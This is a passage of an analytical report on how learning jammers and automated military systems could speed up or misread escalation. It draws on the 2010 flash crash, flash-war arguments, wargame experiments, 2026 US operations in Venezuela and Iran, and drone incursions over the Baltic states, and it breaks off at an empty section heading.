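The radio also delivered 10 per cent more data than the equilibrium strategy would have. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player a certain result against any opponent, and the player can do better only if the opponent makes mistakes. The extra 10 per cent therefore suggests that the jammer was still adjusting to the radio's earlier behaviour. Zhang and colleagues describe their guiding idea as "learning faster than the jammer", and a jammer would likewise benefit from learning faster than the radio. Each side thus has a reason to shorten its learning time, even if neither wants a wider conflict.

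Mutual learning also gives each side a way to mislead the other. The detector that Aissou and colleagues built moves the centre of a category slightly towards every new example it accepts, which helps it follow gradual changes. A jammer might exploit this by changing its signal slowly enough to pull the category for normal traffic towards it. A defender could avoid this by retraining the detector only on trusted recordings, but would then adapt more slowly.

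The players in these models choose settings such as channels, waveforms and power. They cannot launch missiles, so the simulations can show whether two systems keep adapting to each other, but not whether this leads to the use of force.

### When each response is larger than the last

A radio and a jammer can chase each other between channels all day without either using more power. For the contest to escalate, each side has to answer with more than it received. As a simple model, suppose that every response is *k* times as strong as the one before, where strength might mean transmitted power or the number of jammers in use. After *n* responses:

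strength = starting strength × *k*ⁿ

If *k* is 1.2, the strength doubles in about four steps and is 38 times the original after 20. If *k* is 0.8, it falls to 41 per cent after four steps and to about 1 per cent after 20. If *k* is 1, the exchange continues at the same level, as the channel chase does.

The formula does not include the length of a step. With one-second steps and a *k* of 1.2, the strength doubles in four seconds. With two-week steps, the short end of the cycle that observers report in Ukraine, it takes eight weeks. The size of the response determines whether the conflict grows, but people can stop it only if the steps are slow enough for them to intervene. A government that needs an hour to notice and halt the exchange has ample time in the slow case, but in the fast case 3,600 steps will have passed by then. Speed also helps when *k* is below 1. Two fast systems with a *k*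 of 0.8 would calm a contest in 20 seconds, while slower ones might keep it going for months.

The two sides can have different multipliers. If one answers with 1.2 times what it received and the other with 0.8 times, each full exchange multiplies the strength by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the contest fades. One restrained side can therefore be enough to calm the contest if its restraint outweighs the other's excess. But restraint depends on accurate measurement. If both sides intend to answer with 0.8 times what they received but overestimate it by half, the real multiplier is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and the contest grows even though each side believes it is calming it.

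Transmitter power limits this growth. A jammer that starts at 1 watt and can produce at most 10 reaches its limit on the thirteenth step if *k* is 1.2. The force can then switch on more jammers, but only as many as it owns. With one-second steps, two automated forces might reach full power before a duty officer could pick up a telephone. The jamming would then stop growing, but staying at full power could endanger every aircraft and ship nearby.

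*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) gives an example of what can happen without a ceiling. In April 2011, after weeks of reacting to each other, two Amazon sellers' pricing programs had raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. With a *k* of 1.2, a $100 book would reach that price in 68 steps. Nothing physical limits a price on a web page, so the rise stopped only when one of the sellers intervened.

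Transmitter power limits how far a jamming contest can escalate, but weapons could remove that limit. If one side answers full-power jamming by firing a missile at the jammer, the other side can respond with any weapon it has. The simple multiplier does not describe this jump from jamming to missiles, which requires either an order from a person or a rule that someone wrote into the software beforehand.

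### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

The standard example of interacting automated systems going out of control is the US "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Staff from two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, released their findings on 30 September that year, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account at length and adds its own analysis of trading in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the shares of 500 large American companies.

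At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it held. It used a program set to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If traders exchanged 50,000 contracts in one minute, the program's target for the next was 4,500. The program counted all trading alike, whether it came from new investors or from dealers passing the same contracts to one another, so its own sales could set off trading that made it sell faster.

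High-frequency traders, who use software to trade very quickly, bought many of the contracts at first, along with other dealers and some long-term investors. Another group bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. The dealers could absorb little more. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net holdings of the high-frequency traders and other short-term dealers never exceeded 6,000 contracts, 8 per cent of what the fund wanted to sell. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day.

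At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The safeguard detects chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. If a chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points, the exchange stops completing trades but still lets traders enter, change or cancel orders. It then sets a new starting price by auction. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied, and the E-mini soon began to recover.

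Individual shares and funds fared worse. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 levels. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, noted that the E-mini stopped falling at the pause, while the share market, which had no such pause, kept falling. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators' timeline also puts the turning point at the pause. By 3:08, the E-mini was nearly back to its earlier price, and most securities had recovered too.

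This account of the crash does not depend on software that learns. The fund's program followed one crude rule, and Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders kept the same relationship between price changes and their trading while prices collapsed. The crash therefore suggests that a runaway can begin when a fixed rule reacts to its own effects in a system with little spare capacity. A jammer with simple rules could have the same fault, and engineers might overlook it if they tested only the learning parts.

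Some of the details are disputed. The data company Nanex argues that the fund's program never submitted orders that would trade immediately, while a later academic study found that half of its orders were of that kind. The regulators based part of their account on an early version of the analysis by Kirilenko and colleagues, so the two sources are not independent.

### The flash-war argument, step by step

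In Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), the American defence analyst Paul Scharre asks what would happen if military systems ran away as trading programs have. Regulators can suspend trading in a share whose price moves too fast, he argues, but battlefields have no such circuit breakers, so accidents could send a conflict out of control. He calls the result a "flash war". Altmann and Sauer set out a fuller version of the argument for swarms of armed autonomous drones:

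1. Speed wins battles, so armed forces hand decisions to software.
2. In a crisis, opposing swarms operate close together, and each has to react to signs of attack within a split second or risk destruction.
3. Neither side can test its software against the other's beforehand, so nobody knows how the two will interact.
4. A malfunction, a sudden movement or a glint of sunlight that a sensor takes for a rocket flame sets off a real counter-attack.
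5. People have no time to check the alarm, and no authority stands above both sides to stop them.

Altmann and Sauer use Cold War false alarms to show that a fast exchange would remove the time needed to find errors. Sunlight reflected off clouds and a training tape loaded by accident both produced false warnings of nuclear attack. Officers found the errors in time because missiles needed at least 10 minutes to arrive and bombers needed hours.

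Electronic warfare fits the first step better than almost any other military activity. In March 2016, US deputy defence secretary Robert Work said that the United States would delegate authority to machines only where events move faster than humans can react, such as in cyber operations and electronic warfare. He conceded that even this limit might not last if a rival were more willing to trust machines. Jammers that start a stored technique as soon as they recognise a radar are already an example of such delegation.

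The point about testing is also sound. An air force can test its jammer against copies of enemy radars, but it cannot obtain the software that the enemy will load on the first day of a war. How much this matters depends on what the untested system can do. An unexpected interaction in the two-channel game produces a long blackout or a long run of clear messages, but in a swarm armed with explosives it can produce an attack.

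The argument is weakest when applied to a jammer's counter-attack. A jammer that responds to a false alarm transmits noise, which ends when the jammer switches off. Armed swarms carry their own weapons, while a jammer would have to pass its alarm to a weapon, a connection that is technically plausible. Altmann and Sauer note that some existing weapons can automatically target the source of incoming fire, and designers could build one that targets a source of jamming. Two jammers connected to such weapons could be part of a flash war, but without that connection they could produce only heavy interference.

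Altmann and Sauer expect their mechanism to operate only when both sides have autonomous systems. A jamming contest has the same limit, because if one side adapts in a second and the other needs a day, each full exchange still takes about a day.

### How far the market comparison holds

Markets and battlefields differ most in who can call a halt. The exchange's pause stopped every E-mini trader at once, so no one lost by stopping. An armed force that pauses alone stays jammed while its opponent carries on. It can still build limits into its own equipment, and according to the multiplier model, one side's limits may be enough to stop growth. However, the side that holds back puts itself at a disadvantage.

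Five seconds was also long enough because other investors were ready to buy once the selling stopped. In a military crisis, the people able to restore order are commanders and political leaders, who need minutes or hours to learn what has happened. A five-second pause between two jammers would be too short to help them much.

Traders can also undo many of their mistakes. Exchanges cancelled some of the trades made during the crash, and nobody bought the $23.7 million textbook. A missile strike cannot be undone, and jamming is only partly reversible. The radio link returns when the jamming stops, but a drone that crashed in the meantime is still lost.

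The comparison with trading programs can therefore understate the danger of automated weapons, which have no referee and whose results nobody can cancel. It can also overstate the danger of automated jammers, because a trading program can cause the harm by itself, while a jammer needs someone or something else to fire.

### Would armed forces take the risk?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) examines whether AI makes nuclear war more likely. Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, concludes that there is too little evidence to support even a weak empirical claim, and that there are logical arguments on both sides. Several of his points about nuclear stability also apply to jamming.

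His main argument for reassurance is that "militaries want their systems to work". A system that might start an unwanted war doesn't work, and leaders try to avoid arrangements that reduce their control over escalation. American forces have already been slower to adopt AI because it is difficult to validate. The US Air Force's caution about learning jammers, described earlier, is consistent with this.

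However, this restraint may be weaker in electronic warfare than in nuclear command. A faulty jammer looks like a small risk, so a government that would never automate a missile launch might readily automate its jamming, which is roughly the distinction Work made. The danger would then come from how other people or machines respond to the jamming, which tests of the jammer alone would not reveal.

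Horowitz expects confidence in a technology to pass through three stages. People first trust it too much, then too little after disappointments, and with experience their trust comes to match its performance. The greatest danger comes when enthusiasm leads militaries to field a system before engineers have solved its reliability problems. He cites the Patriot air-defence system in 2003, when false confidence in its identification of friend and foe led to missiles being fired at friendly forces. The case matters for jamming because it shows that software can lead to a missile launch even without an automatic trigger, if the people in charge believe its output.

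He also describes how a war could escalate to nuclear use without machines getting out of control. If leaders believe that AI has made conventional war so fast that they could lose before they had time to think, they may prepare to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, or give local commanders authority to fire them. Against this, he argues that nuclear powers already plan for rapid conventional defeat, although he accepts that systems shared between conventional and nuclear forces complicate the argument.

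He concludes that the risk depends heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state that trusts this ability has little reason to risk relying on automation. States that feel more vulnerable may be more tempted, and he names North Korea and possibly Pakistan as examples. If he is right, identical jammers could be much more dangerous between some rivals than between others.

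### Decision time and flight time

Another objection to the flash-war argument is that faster decisions matter only when deciding is the slow part of a response. The total response time is the time to decide plus the time the action takes to reach its target. The table assumes that people decide in five minutes and software in one second.

| Response | Travel time | Total if people decide | Total if software decides |
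|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Almost none | 5 minutes | 1 second |
| Drone attack from 500 metres at 100 km/h | 18 seconds | 5 minutes 18 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Missile attack from 100 kilometres at 300 metres per second | 5.6 minutes | 10.6 minutes | 5.6 minutes |
| Long-range ballistic missile | 30 minutes | 35 minutes | 30 minutes |

Automation makes the jamming exchange 300 times faster and the drone exchange about 17 times faster. It makes the missile exchange from 100 kilometres less than twice as fast and barely changes the long-range missile exchange. On this view, flash dynamics can arise in jamming, in cyber operations and between weapons at very close range, but not between forces whose weapons need many minutes to arrive. The close-range swarms that Altmann and Sauer describe could therefore produce flash dynamics, but most missile responses to jamming could not.

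This is a strong objection to the idea that a war could run from first signal to missile exchange in seconds, but it is weaker as general reassurance. Flight time lets the side under attack check its warning, but it does not help the attacker undo a launch. A government may also choose not to use that time. Altmann and Sauer recall that Cold War governments felt pressure to launch before incoming warheads arrived because they feared losing their own weapons on the ground.

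Leaders also can't use a missile's flight time to decide on a response until they detect the attack. Horowitz notes that faster recognition of a launch could give them more time to think. Jamming can reduce that time by delaying detection. If the delay is 10 minutes, a missile with a 30-minute flight leaves 20 minutes for a decision, and one with a 10-minute flight leaves none.

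## Whether jamming replaces force or opens the way for it

A government may jam a rival to hide a missile launch, or because it does not want to launch one. One view is that jamming replaces force in a crisis, because it rarely kills and stops when the crew switches off the transmitter, which gives leaders a step between protesting and shooting. The opposing view is that jamming comes just before an attack, so a government whose radars suddenly fail must expect a strike. The best evidence for the first view is indirect and comes from experiments on how officers respond to the loss of a drone. The second view has more direct evidence, because American forces began two operations in early 2026 by disrupting their opponents' defences and communications.

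### A step short of shooting

A warship captain who wants an approaching drone to leave can shoot it down or jam its control link. If the jammed drone turns back, its owner loses nothing, and if it crashes, the owner can call the loss a malfunction.

Cases in which a government jammed instead of striking are hard to find, partly because a strike that never happens leaves little public record. The nearest well-documented case involves a cyberattack. In 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off a strike on Iranian targets, and US Cyber Command reportedly attacked Iranian intelligence instead, according to *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Trump may have held back more because the drone had no crew than because a cyberattack was available. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) quotes him as saying that a person on board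 "would have made a big, big difference".

Lin-Greenberg also compares two incidents from 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. In November, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The incidents differed in other ways too, so he designed wargames in which only the type of aircraft changed.

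### Lin-Greenberg's experiments

Twenty-eight people with military experience played in seven teams of three to five. Each team acted as an American planning staff and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional state, Katunia, shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. Lin-Greenberg assigned the players at random. Four teams were told that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three were told that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

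None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, while all three other teams did. If three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes regardless of aircraft type, this split would occur by chance once in 35 times. That is suggestive, but Lin-Greenberg treats the games mainly as evidence about how people reason, because seven games are too few for statistical conclusions.

The drone teams joked about the loss, and one agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator". They still wanted to discourage further attacks. Their proposals included fighter escorts, a show of force near the border, and a threat to use force next time. The other teams spoke more angrily and accepted more risk. Two proposed sending troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

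A survey of 158 US military officers found the same pattern. The officers read a similar story and chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it was crewed, even if the pilot had survived, so deaths alone don't explain the difference.

The players were American, and none played an elected leader, who might worry more about public anger. No opposing team answered their moves, so the games tested only the first response, not the escalation that might follow. Lin-Greenberg also expects restraint to weaken if a state keeps losing drones.

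### How far the results apply to jamming

The experiments did not involve jamming, so any lesson about it is an inference. The inference is strongest when jamming brings down a drone. The owner suffers the same loss as in the wargames but without the provocation of a missile, so it should be at least as restrained. If jamming or spoofing causes a crewed aircraft to crash, the other three teams' result is the relevant one.

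The results are a poor guide to what happens when someone jams an air-defence radar. Jamming kills nobody and may leave the radar undamaged, so there is little to avenge. But it might expose the country's cities or air bases to attack, which losing a Predator does not. Even the drone teams in the wargames worried about what Katunia would do next, and that question is much more urgent for a government that has lost its radar picture.

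Restraint can also encourage more incidents. In a talk reported in *The Remote Revolution*, from Boston University's Pardee School, Lin-Greenberg said that drones make leaders more willing to start confrontations because their own people are not in danger. Cheap, deniable jamming could have the same effect, so a milder weapon does not necessarily make a rivalry safer. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten armed incidents a year each have a 4 per cent chance of starting a wider conflict. The chance that at least one does so is 34 per cent. If jamming halves the risk per incident but raises the number of incidents to 30, the yearly chance rises to 45 per cent.

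### Venezuela, January 2026

On 3 January 2026, American forces flew into Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that helicopters crossed the sea at 100 feet, and that as they neared the coast, Space Command, Cyber Command and other agencies began "layering different effects" to open a path (Breaking Defense, *‘Overwatch’ from space, cyber ops foundational to Maduro mission*, 2026). Aircraft also attacked the air defences. Caine named the Navy's Growler, a jamming aircraft, as part of that force (Fabey, *EA-18Gs helped disable Venezuelan air defences during US attack*).

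Caine's word "effects" could cover jamming, hacking or both. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Wake of Venezuela, Nonkinetic Effects ‘at the Forefront’* cites a later *New York Times* report that Cyber Command attacked the power grid, disabled radars and disrupted radios. A market analyst wrote in Defense One's *Navy EA-18Gs over Iran, Venezuela show rise in aerial electronic attack* (2026) that Venezuelan operators learned of the attack only when their screens went dark.

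RUSI is more cautious. Venezuela's grid had been failing for years, and its Russian- and Chinese-supplied air defences may have been in poor condition, so disabling them may have been easier than the reports suggest. Bombs and missiles also helped disable them. The raid is therefore good evidence that American forces use electronic attack to prepare for an assault, but weak evidence of how well it would work against a capable defender.

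### Iran, February and March 2026

The sequence was similar when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. In a briefing two days later, published as Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), Caine called Cyber Command and Space Command the "first movers" and said they had been "disrupting and degrading and blinding Iran's ability to see, communicate and respond". More than 100 aircraft followed, including some for electronic attack, along with strikes on more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

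Officials did not say which signals Space Command had disrupted. In Breaking Defense's *How US military space operators are likely aiding the fight in Iran* (2026), former officials and outside experts said the work almost certainly included jamming Iranian satellite communications. The US Space Force acknowledges having ground-based jammers for this purpose, which drown out the signals that ground stations send to a satellite. The general in charge of its forces under Space Command said that space capabilities "tend to be used first in any conflict", and gave electronic warfare as an example.

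The evidence of jamming from aircraft is firmer. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force deploys EC-130H Compass Call aircraft* reports that US Central Command confirmed using the EC-130H Compass Call, a transport plane fitted with jammers, against Iranian command networks. Defense One reports that Growlers from two carriers used both jammers and missiles against Iranian radars, communications and air-defence batteries. The disruption could also be very local. The Times of Israel's *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* relays a *Financial Times* report that Israel and the United States disrupted mobile-phone service on the street where Iran's supreme leader was killed, so that anyone trying to warn his bodyguards would hear a busy signal.

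Caine said the disruption left Iran unable to "see, coordinate, or respond effectively". But he also told reporters that American and partner defences had already intercepted hundreds of ballistic missiles. Electronic and cyber attack may have made Iran's response less coordinated but did not prevent it.

The jamming did not start the war either. Trump gave the final order at 3:38 p.m. Washington time on 27 February, more than nine hours before the main attack began, and the United States had been moving ships and aircraft into the region for a month before that. A build-up of several months also preceded the Venezuelan raid. In both operations, electronic attack followed from leaders' decision to use force, so both are cases of deliberate escalation. They support the view that jamming precedes attack, but neither was a jamming contest that grew into a war.

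The two operations also provide little evidence about AI. Defense One says that machine learning is reportedly a growing part of the Growler's electronic attack, helping analyse hostile signals and produce tailored noise. It does not say that machine learning made a difference in either operation.

### What a jammed government should conclude

Most jamming may not lead to an attack, even if every American attack begins with jamming. *Digital Domains Are the New Battlefield* (Williams, 2026) reports that a maritime intelligence firm counted 1,100 instances of interference with satellite navigation in and around the Gulf in the first days of the Iran war. Nobody had yet established who was responsible, and a ship whose displayed position jumped was not necessarily about to be hit.

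A government's conclusion should therefore depend on how likely an attack already seemed. Suppose its radars suffer unexplained interference in 90 per cent of weeks when an attack comes and 10 per cent of weeks when none does. In a calm period, when the chance of an attack in any week is 0.1 per cent, interference raises it to just under 1 per cent. In a crisis, when the chance is already 20 per cent, the same interference raises it to 69 per cent.

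This partly reconciles the two views. In a calm period, a government can reasonably treat jamming as harassment and respond with a protest. After weeks of military build-up, the same jamming may justify putting its forces on alert. But leaders are most likely to want a step short of shooting during a crisis, when the other side has most reason to think that shooting will follow.

The American operations may have strengthened that expectation. Williams notes that the United States has begun to publicise its cyber operations, and RUSI expects China and Russia to study how such effects fit into a raid. A government that has heard Caine describe the sequence twice has more reason to treat the loss of its radars as the start of an attack, even if Washington intends only a warning.

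### Why a technique may be kept secret

*Invisible Doomsday Machines*, by the political scientists Green and Long (2017), explains why some military techniques lose their value once an opponent knows about them. A new tank still works after the enemy has seen it, but a method of disabling a missile's electronics may stop working because the enemy can correct the flaw it exploits.

CANOPY WING was an American electronic warfare programme of the early 1980s, known from East German intelligence sources. Its alleged purpose was to interfere with Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The United States kept it secret because the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses it targeted quite easily. By contrast, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, Washington released radio conversations intercepted from Soviet air defences. This disclosure risked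 less because other sources could supply similar intelligence and the Soviet air-defence forces were unlikely to overhaul their communications quickly.

Green and Long conclude that secrecy makes most sense when a technique is hard to replace and easy to counter. According to the summary of their later article, *Conceal or Reveal*, states are more likely to reveal a capability when they doubt that the opponent can respond. By this reasoning, a state has more reason to hide its best techniques when its opponent's radars and radios adapt quickly.

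Armed forces already do this with ordinary signals. Many radars and radios have wartime reserve modes, which are frequencies, pulse patterns or procedures that crews avoid using in peacetime. A radar crew might train every day with one group of pulse patterns and keep another for war. An opponent that has recorded only the daily patterns will have no match for the wartime ones in its threat library. Jammers can have reserve techniques too.

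A secret technique also has drawbacks. It cannot deter an enemy who does not know it exists, and it may not work as expected. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that weapons tend to underperform when their users have never practised with them in realistic conditions. This is a particular problem for a jammer that learns, because the simulated radars it trains against may differ from the real ones it faces in war.

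Green and Long describe a compromise in which a state shows what a technique can do but hides how it works. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft were a real threat, while apparently feeding it false technical details. Trump did something similar after the Venezuelan raid, whether or not he intended to, when he credited a secret weapon he called "The Discombobulator", a name that suggested an effect but gave foreign engineers almost no information about how to counter it.

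A reserved technique is also a stronger warning of attack than familiar jamming. Suppose a new kind of interference appears in 90 per cent of weeks with an attack, as familiar jamming does, but in only 1 per cent of weeks without one, compared with 10 per cent for familiar jamming. In the crisis described above, it would raise the estimated chance of attack from 20 to 96 per cent. A state that uses its best technique as a mild step short of force may therefore send the most alarming signal it has.

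### When to use a secret technique

A state that waits for an important occasion may find that the opponent has fixed the weakness in the meantime. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, built a model of this choice for cyber weapons, and it can apply to jamming by analogy. The owner sees how much is at stake in the current period and uses the technique only if the stakes reach a chosen threshold. The technique's value, *V*, is:

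*V* = *p*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *p*)*wPV*

Here *p* is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold, and *G* is the average gain when they do. The discount *w* reduces the value of future gains. *S* is the chance that the technique will still work in the next period if the owner uses it now, and *P* is the chance that it will still work if the owner waits. The first half of the formula covers periods when the owner uses the technique and the second half covers periods when the owner holds back. Solving for *V* gives:

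*V* = *pG* ÷ [1 − *wP* + *pw*(*P* − *S*)]

Suppose the stakes in each period depend on the roll of a die and *w* is 0.9, as in Axelrod and Iliev's example. With a threshold of 4, the owner acts on a 4, 5 or 6, so *p* is 0.5 and *G* is 5. If *S* is 0.1 and *P* is 0.9, then *V* = 2.5 ÷ (0.19 + 0.36) = 4.55. The table gives the value of each possible threshold in three cases.

| Lowest roll on which the owner acts | *S* = 0.9, *P* = 0.9 | *S* = 0.1, *P* = 0.9 | *S* = 0.1, *P* = 0.3 |
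|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **18.42** | 3.85 | **3.85** |
| 2 | 17.54 | 4.22 | 3.79 |
| 3 | 15.79 | 4.48 | 3.53 |
| 4 | 13.16 | **4.55** | 3.05 |
| 5 | 9.65 | 4.26 | 2.32 |
| 6 | 5.26 | 3.23 | 1.32 |

If using the technique does not make it less likely to survive, the owner should use it at every opportunity. If the opponent learns from its use but would otherwise probably miss the weakness, it is better to wait for a roll of at least 4. If the opponent will probably fix the weakness anyway, waiting has little value, and the owner should again use the technique on any roll (a threshold of 1).

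In the middle case, waiting is worth only 18 per cent more than immediate use. The advantage is larger when a few events matter far more than the rest, which Axelrod and Iliev consider typical of international affairs. If the six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best policy in the middle case is to act only on the top two, and waiting is worth 61 per cent more than immediate use.

Axelrod and Iliev cite China's use of rare-earth exports as an example of acting too soon. In 2010, when China controlled 97 per cent of world exports, it stopped shipments during a dispute with Japan over a detained trawler captain. Japan released the captain within three days. Importing countries then invested in other sources, which made the same pressure less effective in future. A state that used its best jamming technique to win a minor dispute at sea could make a similar mistake.

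The model shows the direction of these effects better than their size. A critic on a University of Kent blog objected that it requires users to guess probabilities and quantify effects that they can't measure. The model also treats the stakes in each period as independent. Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that this assumption fits very short intervals poorly. It therefore fits a crisis poorly, since one tense day usually follows another. Only one side makes a choice in the model, so it leaves out an opponent who might strike first for fear of a hidden technique.

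### What faster learning would change

If learning systems let an opponent counter a new technique soon after its first use, they lower *S*. As long as *P* stays high, this raises the best threshold, so states save their techniques for serious crises. Each side would then face unfamiliar interference when it has the least time to work out what is happening, and past encounters would be a poor guide to what the other side could do.

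Learning could also lower *P*. Engineers might use AI to attack copies of their own radars and fix the weaknesses before any enemy exploits them. Axelrod and Iliev predict that the harder people search for unknown software flaws, the sooner those who already know of them will use them. If the same holds for jamming, states would use their techniques in routine disputes, and fewer would remain secret when a crisis came. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the opponent learns mainly from being attacked or from testing its own systems.

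Fast learning also shortens a surprise attacker's advantage. Suppose jammed radars recover after 10 minutes. The missile in the earlier flight-time comparison, fired from 100 kilometres away, would arrive before then, in 5.6 minutes. A helicopter flying at 250 kilometres an hour would cover only 42 kilometres before the defenders could see it again. Fast recovery would therefore protect better against a raid like the one on Caracas than against missiles launched nearby.

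In Schelling's model, the less each side would gain from a successful surprise attack, the more suspicion it can tolerate before it attacks. Radars that adapt quickly to jamming would reduce that gain and so improve crisis stability, provided that both governments know how quickly the radars recover.

However, an attacker that expected its jamming to work for only 10 minutes would need to have its missiles ready before the jamming began and launch them almost at once. If it expected an hour, it could blind the radars, watch the reaction and still decide not to fire.

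## How interference is misread: source, intent and effects across borders

When noise fills a coastal radar's screen during a crisis, the crew first has to find out whether the radar is broken or being jammed. If it is being jammed, they need to know whose transmitter is responsible, and their government has to judge what the owner wants. Each answer depends on different evidence, and a jammer that designs its own signals would spoil some of it, chiefly the evidence about who is responsible and why.

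### Telling interference from a fault

An equipment fault usually affects one device. If a ship loses its satellite position while every other ship in port keeps its own, the crew should suspect the receiver. Jamming affects all the receivers in range at about the same time and raises the noise level at their antennas, which a technician can measure. Spoofing leaves subtler traces. The false signals often come from a single direction, while signals from real satellites come from many parts of the sky. A receiver's clock may also jump when it switches to the false signals.

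Natural disturbances can look like jamming. Irregularities in the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere, make satellite signals flicker, an effect called scintillation that can make a receiver lose the signals altogether. In the tropics it occurs mostly in the hours after sunset. Scintillation weakens signals without adding noise, and it covers wide areas regardless of ports and borders. A network of monitoring stations can therefore usually tell it from jamming, but a ship's crew with one receiver often can't.

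New waveforms make little difference to detection, because jamming still has to add energy that a monitor can measure. But a jammer trained to avoid detection, like the one Aissou and colleagues simulated, might learn to imitate ordinary fading.

### Finding the transmitter

A direction finder measures the bearing from which a signal arrives. If two direction finders some distance apart plot their bearings on a map, the transmitter is where the lines cross. At 100 kilometres, a one-degree error shifts a line by about 1.7 kilometres, which is usually accurate enough to identify the country a signal came from but may not be enough to identify the ship. Analysts also compare the signal with their threat library, since a known waveform points to the armed forces that use it.

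That comparison fails when a jammer learns new signals. How much this matters depends on the other evidence. Suppose a government suspects two neighbours equally, then records a signal that one of them uses nine times as often as the other. The probability that this neighbour is responsible rises from 50 to 90 per cent. Direction finders then place the transmitter on the same neighbour's territory, a result 19 times as likely if that neighbour is responsible, and the probability rises to 99.4 per cent. If the signal is new and fits neither neighbour, the location alone still gives 95 per cent, but without the location the probability stays at 50 per cent.

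A powerful jammer is unlikely to stay anonymous, however inventive its software. A jammer 200 kilometres from its target needs 40,000 times the power of one a kilometre away to have the same effect, and no choice of waveform hides where that much power comes from. The timing of interference can also suggest who is responsible. If it starts whenever drones approach a port and stops when they leave, the port's defenders are the obvious suspects.

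Small transmitters are harder to trace. One of the cheap, close-range jammers that Clark and Walton recommend could transmit from a fishing boat for a minute and stop before anyone took the second bearing needed to locate it. Even if a patrol found the boat, it might not learn who had hired it.

### Reading intent

Governments judge intent mostly from context, such as a recent military build-up, but the signal is also evidence. Broad noise could be aimed at anyone, whereas a waveform that defeats only one type of early-warning radar suggests that engineers studied that radar for months and that someone in authority then decided to use the waveform.

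That inference fails with a learning jammer, which might find the same waveform after a few minutes of trial and error while protecting a ship from whatever radar happened to be tracking it. The victim would infer a long-prepared plan that never existed. The jammer's owner might not know what the jammer had transmitted. If the victim's government called to ask whether the other side was attacking its warning radar, an official could honestly answer no, and the caller, who had the recording, would think the official was lying. No known incident has followed this course, but it is the clearest way that learning, rather than jamming in general, could make misreading worse.

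### Ukrainian drones in NATO airspace

During 2026, drones that Ukraine had launched at Russia repeatedly strayed over Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland, all members of NATO. Their governments had to infer why the drones had gone off course, and Russian interference was one possible cause.

Suppose a drone is flying north just inside Russia, and a false signal makes its receiver report a position 30 kilometres east of the true one. The autopilot corrects by steering 30 kilometres west, which may take the drone into Estonia. A wrong coordinate entered before launch could also send it there.

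Estonia has published the fullest count. Defence Minister Martin Herem said that Ukrainian drones had entered its airspace 39 times on 12 days and that six had fallen on its territory (Daily Baltic, 2026, *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times*). One hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant on 25 March, and two more came down on 31 March. On 19 May, a Romanian fighter destroyed another in NATO's first interception of a drone over Estonia (Myronyshena, 2026, *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*). *Drohnenangriffe in baltischen Staaten* (Tricarico, 2026) reports that in June a farmer mowing in south-east Estonia found a wreck carrying about 5 kilograms of explosive, and that French Rafale jets shot down a drone over Latvia early that month.

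Herem said the cause could have been human or technical errors in setting the routes, or electronic interference, gunfire or missiles from Russian air defences. Hanno Pevkur, defence minister in June, blamed Russian electronic warfare, but told 24 Канал in the same answer that Estonia did not know this for certain.

The numbers don't show whether spoofing or typing errors sent the drones off course. Herem said that Ukraine had used thousands of drones against targets near Estonia over the period. If that means at least 2,000, no more than about 2 per cent strayed, a share that either occasional spoofing or occasional typing errors could explain. The incursions clustered on a few nights, but so did the Ukrainian raids. Flight records from a recovered drone would be better evidence, because they might show whether its reported position had jumped. The parts found in Estonia have given no reason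 to doubt Kyiv's statement that it did not deliberately route drones through Estonian airspace, but that does not show that Russia diverted them.

None of these officials or reports attributes a diversion to AI. Even if Russian interference caused every diversion, an ordinary jammer or spoofer would have been enough.

### The night of 11 November

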